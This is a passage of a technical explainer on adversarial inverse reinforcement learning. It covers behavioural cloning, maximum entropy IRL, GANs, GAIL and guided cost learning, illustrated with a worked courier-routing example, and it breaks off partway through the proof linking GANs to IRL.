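# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its link to generative adversarial networks

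## Before 2016: Learning from demonstrations, and generative adversarial networks

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an expert's goals from recordings of the expert's behaviour. The methods train a policy, which acts in an environment, against a classifier, which distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The classifier's output serves as the policy's reward. In some of the methods, the classifier also contains a reward function that engineers can extract and use to train new policies, possibly in a different environment.

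Generative adversarial networks are trained through a contest of the same form. They learn to produce samples, such as images, that resemble a set of real ones. In 2016 researchers proved that the two procedures are the same algorithm under certain conditions, and many researchers have since studied how far the extracted reward can be trusted. Both procedures build on older ideas, starting with the standard description of an agent that acts for reward.

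### Markov decision processes and soft-optimal policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and dynamics, which give the probability of each possible next state after an action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function r gives a number for each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

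Suppose a courier has to get from a depot to a customer. The courier can take a back road straight there, for a reward of 1, or drive to a junction, for a reward of 0. From the junction, a highway (reward 2) and a village road (reward 0) both lead to the customer. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s, and the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better the action is than following the policy in that state. An optimal courier always takes the highway, so the depot has value 2. The back road has a Q-value of 1, so its advantage is −1.

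Real experts are less consistent than that. A common way to model them is to add a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the return, which yields a "soft" optimal policy: good actions are likely, and poor ones are rare without being impossible. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the equations that such a policy satisfies:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

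Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) = exp A(s,a)

Here s′ is the next state and E is an average over the dynamics. These equations differ from the ordinary ones for an optimal agent only in replacing the maximum over actions with a smooth version, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For the courier, the soft value of the junction is log(e² + e⁰), about 2.13, and that of the depot is log(e^2.13 + e¹), about 2.41. The soft-optimal courier therefore heads for the junction with probability exp(2.13 − 2.41), or about 0.76, and from there takes the highway with probability 0.88.

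### Copying the expert's actions

When no reward has been specified, an agent can instead learn from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an expert. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the methods for doing this into those that replicate the expert's behaviour directly and those that try to infer the objective behind it.

Direct replication, or behavioural cloning, is supervised learning on pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise the average of −log π(a|s) over those pairs. An early success was ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project in which a neural network with one hidden layer of five units learned to map camera images to steering actions.

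Cloning can fail because a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a learner that makes one mistake may face observations quite unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another. For example, a courier trained only on flawless trips has no data on what to do after missing the highway exit.

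If a clone errs with probability ε at each of H steps and never recovers, an error at step t loses the reward from t onwards, and the expected total loss is roughly εH²/2. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is about 5 steps' worth of reward, whereas a clone that recovered at once from every error would lose about 0.1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) makes this quadratic growth precise for a deterministic expert. With |S| states and N demonstrations, cloning achieves an error of order |S|H²/N. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid the H² factor in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert during training.

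That worst case depends on a specially constructed environment, and other results are mixed. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that, with discrete states and actions, changing the loss function alone can remove the penalty for long horizons. It also cites a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in continuous control, which a robot arm needs, no change to the learning procedure avoids errors that compound exponentially. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) likewise proves that a clone can satisfy a standard bound on its supervised error and still have that error grow as 2^H. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that the deeper cause may be misspecification (a class of policies that cannot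 represent the expert with any amount of data) rather than a shortage of demonstrations.

Cloning is nonetheless still useful. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, notes that policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks on which the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison failed. When a policy fails, it advises engineers to check factors such as data coverage and the shift between training and deployment before blaming supervised learning itself.

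### Inferring the reward, and why many rewards fit

A clone also contains no information about the purpose of the behavior it copies. If a landslide closes the highway, a record of past turns would help the courier little, but a reward function would still rank the remaining roads. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a cost function for foot placement from expert demonstrations. The robot's planner could then apply that function to other terrain.

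Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that popularised the task in 2000, began by characterising the large set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) call recovering the exact reward ill-posed, noting the degenerate case in which every reward is zero and so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. For example, if a courier with three routes always takes the highway, the highway's reward could be 2 and the others' 1 and 0, but it could also be 200 with the others unchanged, or all three could be zero.

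A theorem from 1999 identifies which part of this ambiguity is harmless. The theorem arose from a practical problem with reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the bonus on every lap.

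Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of bonus never has this effect. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, a "potential", and replace the reward by

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms leave the optimal policies unchanged because they lower Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the actions keep the same ranking. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policies. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change can make a policy that is optimal for the new reward suboptimal for the old one. In the cyclist's case, a potential would have subtracted on the return leg whatever it added on the way to the goal.

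In the courier example, suppose the junction has potential 5 and the depot and customer have potential 0. The reward for driving to the junction is now 5 instead of 0, the reward for taking the highway is −3 instead of 2, and the reward for taking the village road is −5 instead of 0. Each route's total reward is unchanged, so an observer of the courier's trips cannot tell whether the courier likes the junction and dislikes the roads out of it, or simply likes the highway.

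Gleave and Toyer extend the result to soft-optimal policies. Shaping still leaves the policy unchanged, but scaling the rewards now changes it. Doubling all the rewards raises the share of the soft courier's trips that use the highway from 67% to 87%. IRL can therefore use the randomness of an expert's choices to infer how strongly the expert prefers one route to another, but it still can't infer the shaping. The theorem holds for all dynamics as long as Φ applies to the state that the agent actually reaches. A learned reward that attaches the bonus to an action instead can produce the wrong policy once the dynamics change. AIRL, a 2017 method, addressed this problem.

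### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Before 2008, one approach to IRL was to describe each trajectory by features, for instance miles of highway and number of left turns, and to look for a policy whose average features match the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, such a policy earns exactly what the expert earns. Many policies and many mixtures of policies pass this test, however. Ziebart and colleagues settled the choice by taking the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the features and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it adds no preference that the data do not support. When the dynamics are deterministic, that distribution has a simple form:

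p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, r(τ) is its total reward, and Z is the partition function, the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72.

| Route | Total reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
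| Highway | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Back road | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Village road | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Sum (Z) | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

The soft-optimal courier produces these same probabilities one decision at a time (0.76 × 0.88 ≈ 0.67), and Z is the exponential of the depot's soft value, e^2.41. Gleave and Toyer prove that this holds whenever the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic.

Learning consists of finding the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of one demonstration is r(τ) − log Z. Differentiating log Z gives the average of the reward's gradient over the model's own trajectories, so the gradient of the average log-likelihood L is

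∇L = (average of ∇r over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇r over the model's trajectories).

Training raises the reward of whatever the expert does more often than the model, lowers it for whatever the expert does less often, and stops when the averages match. Suppose that real couriers take the highway on 80% of trips and that the highway's reward is the only unknown. At a reward of 2, the model predicts 67% and the gradient is 0.8 − 0.67 = 0.13, so training raises the reward to about 2.7, where the model also predicts 80%.

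Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip it had not seen, the model predicted a most likely route that matched the driver's over 78.8% of the distance on average. The route with the shortest expected travel time matched 72.4%, and the route from an earlier IRL model, which assigned probabilities separately at each turn, matched 77.3%. The researchers report that the gains are statistically significant, though the gain over the turn-by-turn model is small.

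The model's average takes the most computation because it requires Z or something equivalent. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so two choices at each of 50 steps already make about 10¹⁵. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by working backwards from the end states and adding up the contribution of each state once, much as the soft value equations do. This requires a list of all the states and full knowledge of the dynamics, which are available for a road map but not for a robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown friction. Since Z depends on the reward, the calculation must also be repeated after every reward update. Guided cost learning, a 2016 algorithm, estimates Z from sampled trajectories instead.

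When outcomes are random, the obvious extension of the formula multiplies exp(r(τ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path, but Gleave and Toyer show that this can mislead. In their example, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a certain path of two steps, or try a shortcut that is equally likely to end at the goal or in a state worth −100. The extended formula treats the good outcome as one the agent can choose, with only log 2 subtracted from its reward. With enough discounting, it therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the certain path always has the higher expected return. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL, a later version also by Ziebart, removes the error by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The soft value equations above belong to that version. Several of the adversarial methods still build on the simpler formula, and their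 proofs assume deterministic dynamics.

An energy-based model assigns every data point x an energy E(x) and sets p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, so that low energy means high probability. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, point out that maximum entropy IRL is a special case in which the data points are trajectories and the energy is the cost, c = −r. Generative modelling therefore has the same problem with Z, and researchers there usually handled it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method draws samples from the model through a long series of small random changes, and it can take arbitrarily long to cover a distribution with several separate peaks.

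### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed a way to train a generative model that needs neither Z nor a Markov chain. A generator turns random noise into a sample x. A discriminator takes a sample and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data and not from the generator. Write p for the distribution of the data, q for that of the generator's samples, and E with a subscript for the average over each. The discriminator minimises the usual loss for a two-way classifier,

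L_D = −E_p[log D(x)] − E_q[log(1 − D(x))],

while the generator minimises

L_G = E_q[log(1 − D(x))],

which falls as the discriminator takes more generated samples for real ones. Training alternates between the two, a few updates of the discriminator and then one of the generator. Early on this can stall. Generated samples are at first so poor that D(x) is close to 0, where the generator's loss is nearly flat and gives little guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator minimise −E_q[log D(x)] in practice, which has the same resting point and a much stronger gradient at the start.

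For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has an exact formula. At any single point x, the discriminator's choice of D(x) affects only the quantity

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)),

which it should make as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and solving for D(x) gives

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

If expert couriers take the highway on 80% of trips (p = 0.8) and a generator of imitation trips does so on 50% (q = 0.5), the best discriminator assigns a highway trip a probability D = 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62, of being the expert's. The odds D/(1 − D) are 1.6, which equals p/q. A well-trained classifier thus measures how much more often the expert does something than the imitator, without being given either frequency.

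When the generator matches the data, p and q are equal and D(x) is 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues show that this is the only point where the game can settle if both sides play perfectly. With the best discriminator, L_D equals log 4 minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A generator that tries to maximize L_D therefore does best only when q = p.

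The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and that the generator can represent any distribution. Real networks meet neither condition, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their multilayer networks had no theoretical guarantees. They also warned that training the generator too long without updating the discriminator can cause the generator to collapse, producing nearly the same sample from many different noise inputs.

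The original networks also offered no way to compute q(x), the probability of drawing a given sample x. With a stochastic policy, by contrast, the learner can evaluate π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

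## 2016: Imitating an expert with a trained classifier (GAIL)

Many IRL algorithms are slow because they rerun reinforcement learning after every change to the reward. Researchers often judge the learned reward only by how well a policy trained on it performs. If they only want the policy, learning the reward first may be unnecessary work. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) worked out which policy this two-step process would produce and how to train that policy directly. Their method, GAIL, does this with the discriminator of a generative adversarial network.

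Their derivation uses costs, c = −r, and describes behaviour by how often it visits each state and action.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The soft-optimal courier, for example, has an occupancy of 0.24 for the back road, 0.76 for the drive to the junction, 0.67 for the highway and 0.09 for the village road.

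A policy's expected cost is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected cost under every cost function. The occupancy measure also determines the policy in the states it visits. For example, dividing the highway's 0.67 by the junction's total of 0.76 recovers the courier's 0.88 probability of choosing the highway there. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that two policies with equal occupancy measures agree in every state they reach but can differ in other states.

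Matching occupancy also limits the damage from compounding errors. Bergerault and colleagues cite two standard bounds on how much return an imitator loses relative to the expert. If ε is the total difference between the two occupancy measures, each scaled to sum to 1, the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). If ε is instead the average difference between the action probabilities in the expert's states, which is closer to what behavioural cloning controls, the bound is ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, the bounds are 100ε and 10,000ε. The drawback of matching occupancy is that a learner can only measure its own occupancy by acting in the environment.

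### From a cost to a matching problem

If the cost can be any function of state and action, IRL will overfit a small set of demonstrations. Ho and Ermon therefore add a convex regulariser ψ(c), a penalty that makes some cost functions less acceptable than others. Regularised IRL then looks for the cost that solves

max_c min_π { Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − H(π) − ψ(c) }.

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy, and the sum runs over all states and actions. A good cost function gives the expert a lower cost than any other policy, by as wide a margin as possible. Reinforcement learning then fixes this cost function and finds the policy that minimises the same expression.

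The expression is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost. Under those conditions a minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to trade places, so the policy that comes out of IRL followed by reinforcement learning also solves

min_π { −H(π) + max_c [ Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) ] }.

The entropy term is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, which rules out ties between policies. The inner maximum is a standard object in optimisation, the convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ*. It depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures, so the whole problem reduces to

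min_π { ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π) }.

The cost no longer appears. IRL followed by reinforcement learning finds a high-entropy policy whose occupancy is close to the expert's, and the regulariser determines how that closeness is measured.

Suppose first that ψ is constant, so that every cost is equally acceptable. If the learner visits some state-action pair more often than the expert does, the maximization over costs can assign that pair an arbitrarily high cost, which makes the penalty infinite. The penalty is finite only if the learner matches the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon describe the costs in this case as dual variables that enforce the constraint ρ_π = ρ_E.

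Exact matching is useless in practice because a few hundred recorded steps cover almost none of a robot's possible states, and a learner that had to match them exactly could never visit any others. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, although the paper's experiments mostly use continuous ones.

### Apprenticeship learning as a special case

Apprenticeship learning, an older approach, finds a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every cost in a chosen class C. With the entropy bonus added, it corresponds in Ho and Ermon's framework to a regulariser that is zero for costs in C and infinite for all others.

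Two classes of cost function were common, and both define the cost as a weighted sum of hand-written features. If the weight vector can have length at most 1, the penalty is the distance between the learner's and the expert's average features. This is the feature matching that preceded maximum entropy IRL. If the weights must be positive and add up to 1, the penalty is the learner's largest excess cost over the expert on any single feature.

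Both penalties take little computation, and an earlier algorithm by Ho and colleagues had used them to train large neural-network policies. But C may contain no cost function that explains the expert. Suppose an expert courier always drives through the junction and takes the highway, and the only feature is the number of visits to the junction. A learner that always takes the village road matches that feature, so the penalty is zero and training stops.

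### A regulariser that produces a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows almost any cost but does not demand an exact match. They chose

ψ_GA(c) = E_E[ g(c(s,a)) ], with g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c),

where E_E is a sum weighted by the expert's occupancy. The formula applies if the cost is negative everywhere, and ψ_GA is infinite otherwise.

The formula looks arbitrary until one writes the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D lies between 0 and 1. Every negative cost corresponds to exactly one such D. Then g(c) = −log(1 − D) − log D, and the quantity inside the conjugate becomes

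Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) log(1 − D) + ρ_E [log(1 − D) + log D] = Σ ρ_π log(1 − D) + ρ_E log D.

The two terms in ρ_E log(1 − D) cancel. What remains is the negative of the discriminator's loss from Goodfellow and colleagues' networks, with the expert's state-action pairs as the real data and the learner's as the generated data. Maximising over costs is therefore the same as training the best possible classifier D(s,a). (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their D is high for the learner.)

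As in those networks, playing against the best classifier means minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Up to constants, GAIL solves

min_π { JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π) },

where JS is that divergence and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the entropy bonus. Unlike the penalties based on features, this divergence is zero only when the occupancy measures are identical. It also stays finite when they differ, so a learner may visit states that the recordings happen to miss. Other classification losses lead to other divergences in the same way.

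### The algorithm

GAIL starts from a randomly initialised policy and discriminator, both neural networks, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator by a gradient step that raises log D(s,a) on the expert's data and log(1 − D(s,a)) on the policy's.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning with the reward r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)), plus the entropy bonus if λ is above zero.

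For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities. The limit matters because the reward comes from noisy samples and changes in every round.

In an image-generating network, the generator learns from gradients that pass back through the discriminator to the pixels. In GAIL, the environment determines which states follow the policy's actions, and the learner has no formula for that response to differentiate. The policy instead receives a reward for confusing the discriminator (*Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, 2018). The update for each action uses the sum of the immediate and later rewards, so an action scores lower if it leads to unfamiliar states, even if it looks like the expert's. Behavioural cloning lacks this correction. Because GAIL's reward is positive, it can teach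 an agent to prolong an episode instead of finishing the task (*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, 2020).

Suppose again that expert couriers take the highway on 80% of trips and the learner on 50%. The best discriminator gives the highway D = 0.62 and the other routes, taken together, D = 0.29. The rewards are 0.96 and 0.34, so the policy update makes the learner more likely to take the highway.

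### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic reinforcement learning problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The rest used the MuJoCo physics simulator and ranged from Reacher, a two-jointed arm, to Humanoid, a walking figure with 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. The expert for each task was a policy trained with TRPO on the task's true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 10 on the classic tasks, 4 to 25 on most MuJoCo tasks and 80 to 240 on Humanoid.

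The baselines were behavioural cloning and the two forms of apprenticeship learning. The scores below are from the five locomotion tasks, using the fewest demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Average-feature matching | Worst-feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
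| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

GAIL reached expert level on three of the five tasks from four demonstrations, about 200 steps in total. Behavioral cloning partly caught up when given more data. With 25 demonstrations it scored 3,719 on HalfCheetah and 3,384 on Hopper, but on Humanoid it reached only 5,661 even with 240.

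GAIL did not do best on every task. On Hopper, matching average features did about as well. On the mountain-car task, feature matching scored slightly higher than GAIL at three of the four dataset sizes, though the differences were well within the noise. Cloning was clearly the best method on Reacher, scoring −11 with four demonstrations. The expert scored −4 and a random policy −43. GAIL without an entropy bonus averaged −67, worse than random, and a small bonus (λ = 0.001) improved this to −32. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every other task, so most of the paper's results did not use the entropy term that the derivation relies on.

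They also repeated training from different random starting points only on Reacher and the three classic tasks, so the table gives little idea of how much results vary between training runs. Later work found this variation to be a real problem.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but many steps in the simulator. Most of the MuJoCo tasks took 25 million steps and Humanoid took 75 million, comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning to reduce the number of steps.

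### Descendants, and GAIL as a baseline

GAIL needs the expert's actions, which a video does not record. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019; first released in 2018) introduced GAIfO, which replaces D(s,a) with D(s,s′), a classifier of transitions between states. The same derivation works with the occupancy of transitions, but this occupancy does not determine a unique policy, because different actions can have the same effect. In the paper's simulated tasks, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL without using the expert's actions. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) extends GAIfO to demonstrations that the learner's body cannot fully reproduce.

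Some researchers still apply GAIL itself. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) reports that GAIL imitated trained policies well when the robots had to gather in one place, but did little better than random policies when they had to spread out. More often, researchers now compare other methods against GAIL. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) uses GAIL trained on demonstrations of mixed quality as a baseline, and GAIL trained on only the best demonstrations as an "oracle".

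GAIL often does badly as a baseline. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) gave each method one expert trajectory and a million steps of practice on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant. On a scale where the expert averages about 106, GAIL averaged 1.9, cloning 4.6 and the paper's own method 99. GAIL did well on these tasks in 2016, but with 25 times as much practice. The smaller budget may not fully explain its low score, since GAIfO scored 39 in the same comparison with less information. Differences in implementation and tuning probably matter too, so low GAIL scores in such comparisons are hard to interpret.

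Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *LocoMuJoCo*. They trained a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid robot to reproduce 12 recorded human movements, changing only the reward. The median joint error with GAIL's discriminator was about 1.8 times as high as with a hand-designed reward for tracking the recorded motion. Both used the same settings, so GAIL was not tuned separately. The software includes GAIL "primarily as a comparison baseline". However, tracking requires a reference pose for every moment, whereas GAIL needs only an unordered collection of expert data.

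### Why no reward is left at the end

GAIL trains its policy on a reward from the discriminator, but an engineer can't rely on a saved discriminator to train another policy later, because the rewards depend on how the current learner behaves. In the courier example, when the learner takes the highway on 50% of trips, the reward is 0.96 for the highway and 0.34 for the other routes. If the learner overshoots to 95%, the best discriminator reverses the order, giving 0.61 for the highway and 1.61 for the rest. At 80%, the expert's own rate, D is 1/2 for every route, and each route's reward is log 2, or 0.69.

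The expert's preferences stayed the same throughout. The discriminator measures the ratio between the expert's behaviour and the current learner's, so its reward is a correction to that particular learner. If the first of these rewards were frozen and used to train a new courier, the courier would always take the highway. With the second, it would never take the highway, and with the third, it would have no reason to prefer any route. A reusable reward has to stay fixed and still lead a newly initialised policy to the expert's behaviour.

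*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) also points out that GAIL implicitly returns a reward function, but that full training flattens it. As the imitation improves, the discriminator holds less information about the reward.

When D is 1/2 everywhere, only the entropy bonus still changes the policy, pushing it away from the expert towards randomness. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, prove that a perfect match is therefore not an equilibrium of GAIL's training unless λ = 0. With λ = 0.1, the courier would settle at taking the highway on about 76% of trips, with rewards of 0.72 for the highway and 0.60 for the alternative. The gap between these rewards reflects a preference for the highway, but it is just λ times the log-odds of the learner's own choice, which the policy already provides. Actual training runs often oscillate instead of settling, as Luo and colleagues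 also report.

A discriminator's output can be nearly constant even when the imitation is poor. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on Klask, a table-top game in which each player steers a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The agent played poorly and mostly drifted towards the centre. The researchers then took recorded expert situations and varied only the distance between peg and ball. As the distance grew, the discriminator's output D fell steadily, but only from 0.52 to 0.50, so the discriminator had learned that experts stay near the ball but barely changed its output in response. They caution that the learner could move up to five times as fast as the expert, so the discriminator may have relied on speed instead.

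GAIL's discriminator is a single network with no separate part for the reward. Also in 2016, Finn and colleagues proposed a discriminator whose formula includes the learner's own probabilities, so the reward remains even when D reaches 1/2.

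## 2016: Why a GAN can be the same algorithm as inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy IRL depends on the partition function Z, the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over all trajectories τ, which nobody can compute exactly for a robot arm. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) estimated Z from the trajectories a policy produces as it learns. Later in 2016, they and Paul Christiano proved that this algorithm is a generative adversarial network (GAN) with an unusual discriminator.

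### Estimating Z from a policy's own samples

Importance sampling estimates a sum from random samples. Take any distribution q that gives every trajectory some probability, and divide each term by q:

Z = Σ exp(−c(τ)) = Σ q(τ) · exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) = E_q[ exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ) ].

The last expression is an average over q, so we can estimate it from a batch of trajectories sampled from q, without listing every possible trajectory or knowing the dynamics.

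How well this works depends on the sampling policy q. The courier's three routes have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and Z is 11.11. Suppose q takes the highway on only 1% of trips and splits the rest evenly between the other two routes. A batch of ten trips then usually contains no highway trip, and the estimate is about 3.8. Roughly one batch in ten does contain a highway trip, which has a weight of 739 and raises the estimate to about 77. The estimates average to the correct Z, but each one is far off. If q instead takes each route with probability proportional to exp(−c), every trip has the same weight, 11.11, and a single trip gives Z exactly.

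Earlier sampling methods fixed q in advance. Guided cost learning trains it by reinforcement learning on the current cost, with the loss

L_sampler(q) = E_q[c(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)].

The second term is the negative entropy, so training pushes the policy toward low costs while keeping it as random as possible. The minimum is at q = exp(−c)/Z, the ideal sampler. If the cost is right, this is also the expert's distribution, so training produces both a cost function and a policy that imitates the expert.

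In each iteration, the algorithm runs the policy, updates the cost using all the trajectories collected so far, and then improves the policy a little on the new cost instead of retraining it fully.

Sampling from the policy alone caused a further problem. If no sampled trajectory resembles the demonstrations, the network can keep lowering the demonstrations' cost while the estimate of Z stays where it is, and the loss falls without limit. Finn, Levine and Abbeel report that this happened frequently with small batches. They therefore added the demonstrations to the samples. Lowering the demonstrations' cost now raises the estimate of Z too, and the estimate varies less, because demonstrations are exactly the low-cost trajectories that a poor sampler misses. The loss becomes

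L_cost(θ) = E_p[c(τ)] + log E_μ[ exp(−c(τ)) / (½p̃(τ) + ½q(τ)) ],

where θ stands for the parameters of the cost, p is the expert's distribution, μ is an equal mixture of p and q, and p̃ is a rough estimate of p. In the robot experiments p̃ was a single Gaussian fitted to the demonstrations. Since the samples also include trajectories from earlier policies, the average density of those policies took the place of q.

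### What the robot experiments found

In the experiments, people gave a PR2 robot between 25 and 30 demonstrations per task by moving its arm by hand. One task was to put a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack, and the other was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot could locate only by camera. The cost was a small neural network, with two penalties to keep it from overfitting. One penalized abrupt changes of cost along a trajectory, and the other penalized demonstrations whose cost failed to fall steadily towards the goal. The baseline, relative entropy IRL, also estimates Z from samples but never adapts the sampling distribution.

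| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy trained together with the cost | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The robot never succeeded at pouring when the cost function had no hidden layers, so the task needed a neural network. Finn, Levine and Abbeel had also written a cost function for the plate task by hand, but the resulting motion was forceful enough to crack a plate.

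On the pouring task, the learned cost worked much less well for new cup positions than the policy trained alongside it. The researchers explain that the cost fits the demonstrations only locally because the samples come from a narrow region. For hard tasks, they advised keeping the policy and discarding the cost. Two tasks on one robot are limited evidence, but they show that a method can include an explicit cost function without producing a reusable one.

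### A discriminator that knows the policy's probabilities

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator in a GAN is D = p/(p + q). An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole expression from examples. When the generator is a policy, half of it is already available: with deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state, q(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities along the trajectory. Finn and colleagues, in their paper with Christiano, insert that known value and leave the network to learn only p, for which they use the maximum entropy formula:

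D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

The log-odds show how small the change is:

log [D/(1 − D)] = −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ).

A programmer can take a standard classifier, treat its output as −c and its trainable constant as −log Z, and subtract log q before converting the result to a probability. This discriminator is optimal when exp(−c)/Z = p, whatever the current policy. The correct cost is therefore a fixed target, unlike the reward in GAIL, which changes with the learner. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence from the policy could also make training more stable, though their paper contains no experiments.

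### The proof

The claim that this GAN and guided cost learning perform the same updates has three parts: the discriminator estimates Z in the same way, the gradient of its loss matches that of L_cost, and the generator's loss matches L_sampler.

Write m(τ) = ½exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½q(τ). This is the model's own estimate of the density of the mixture μ, and it makes D equal to exp(−c)/(2Zm) and 1 − D equal to q/(2m). Substituting both into the discriminator's loss, −E_p[log D] − E_q[log(1 − D)], gives

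L_D = log Z + E_p[c] − E_q[log q] + 2E_μ[log m] + 2 log 2.

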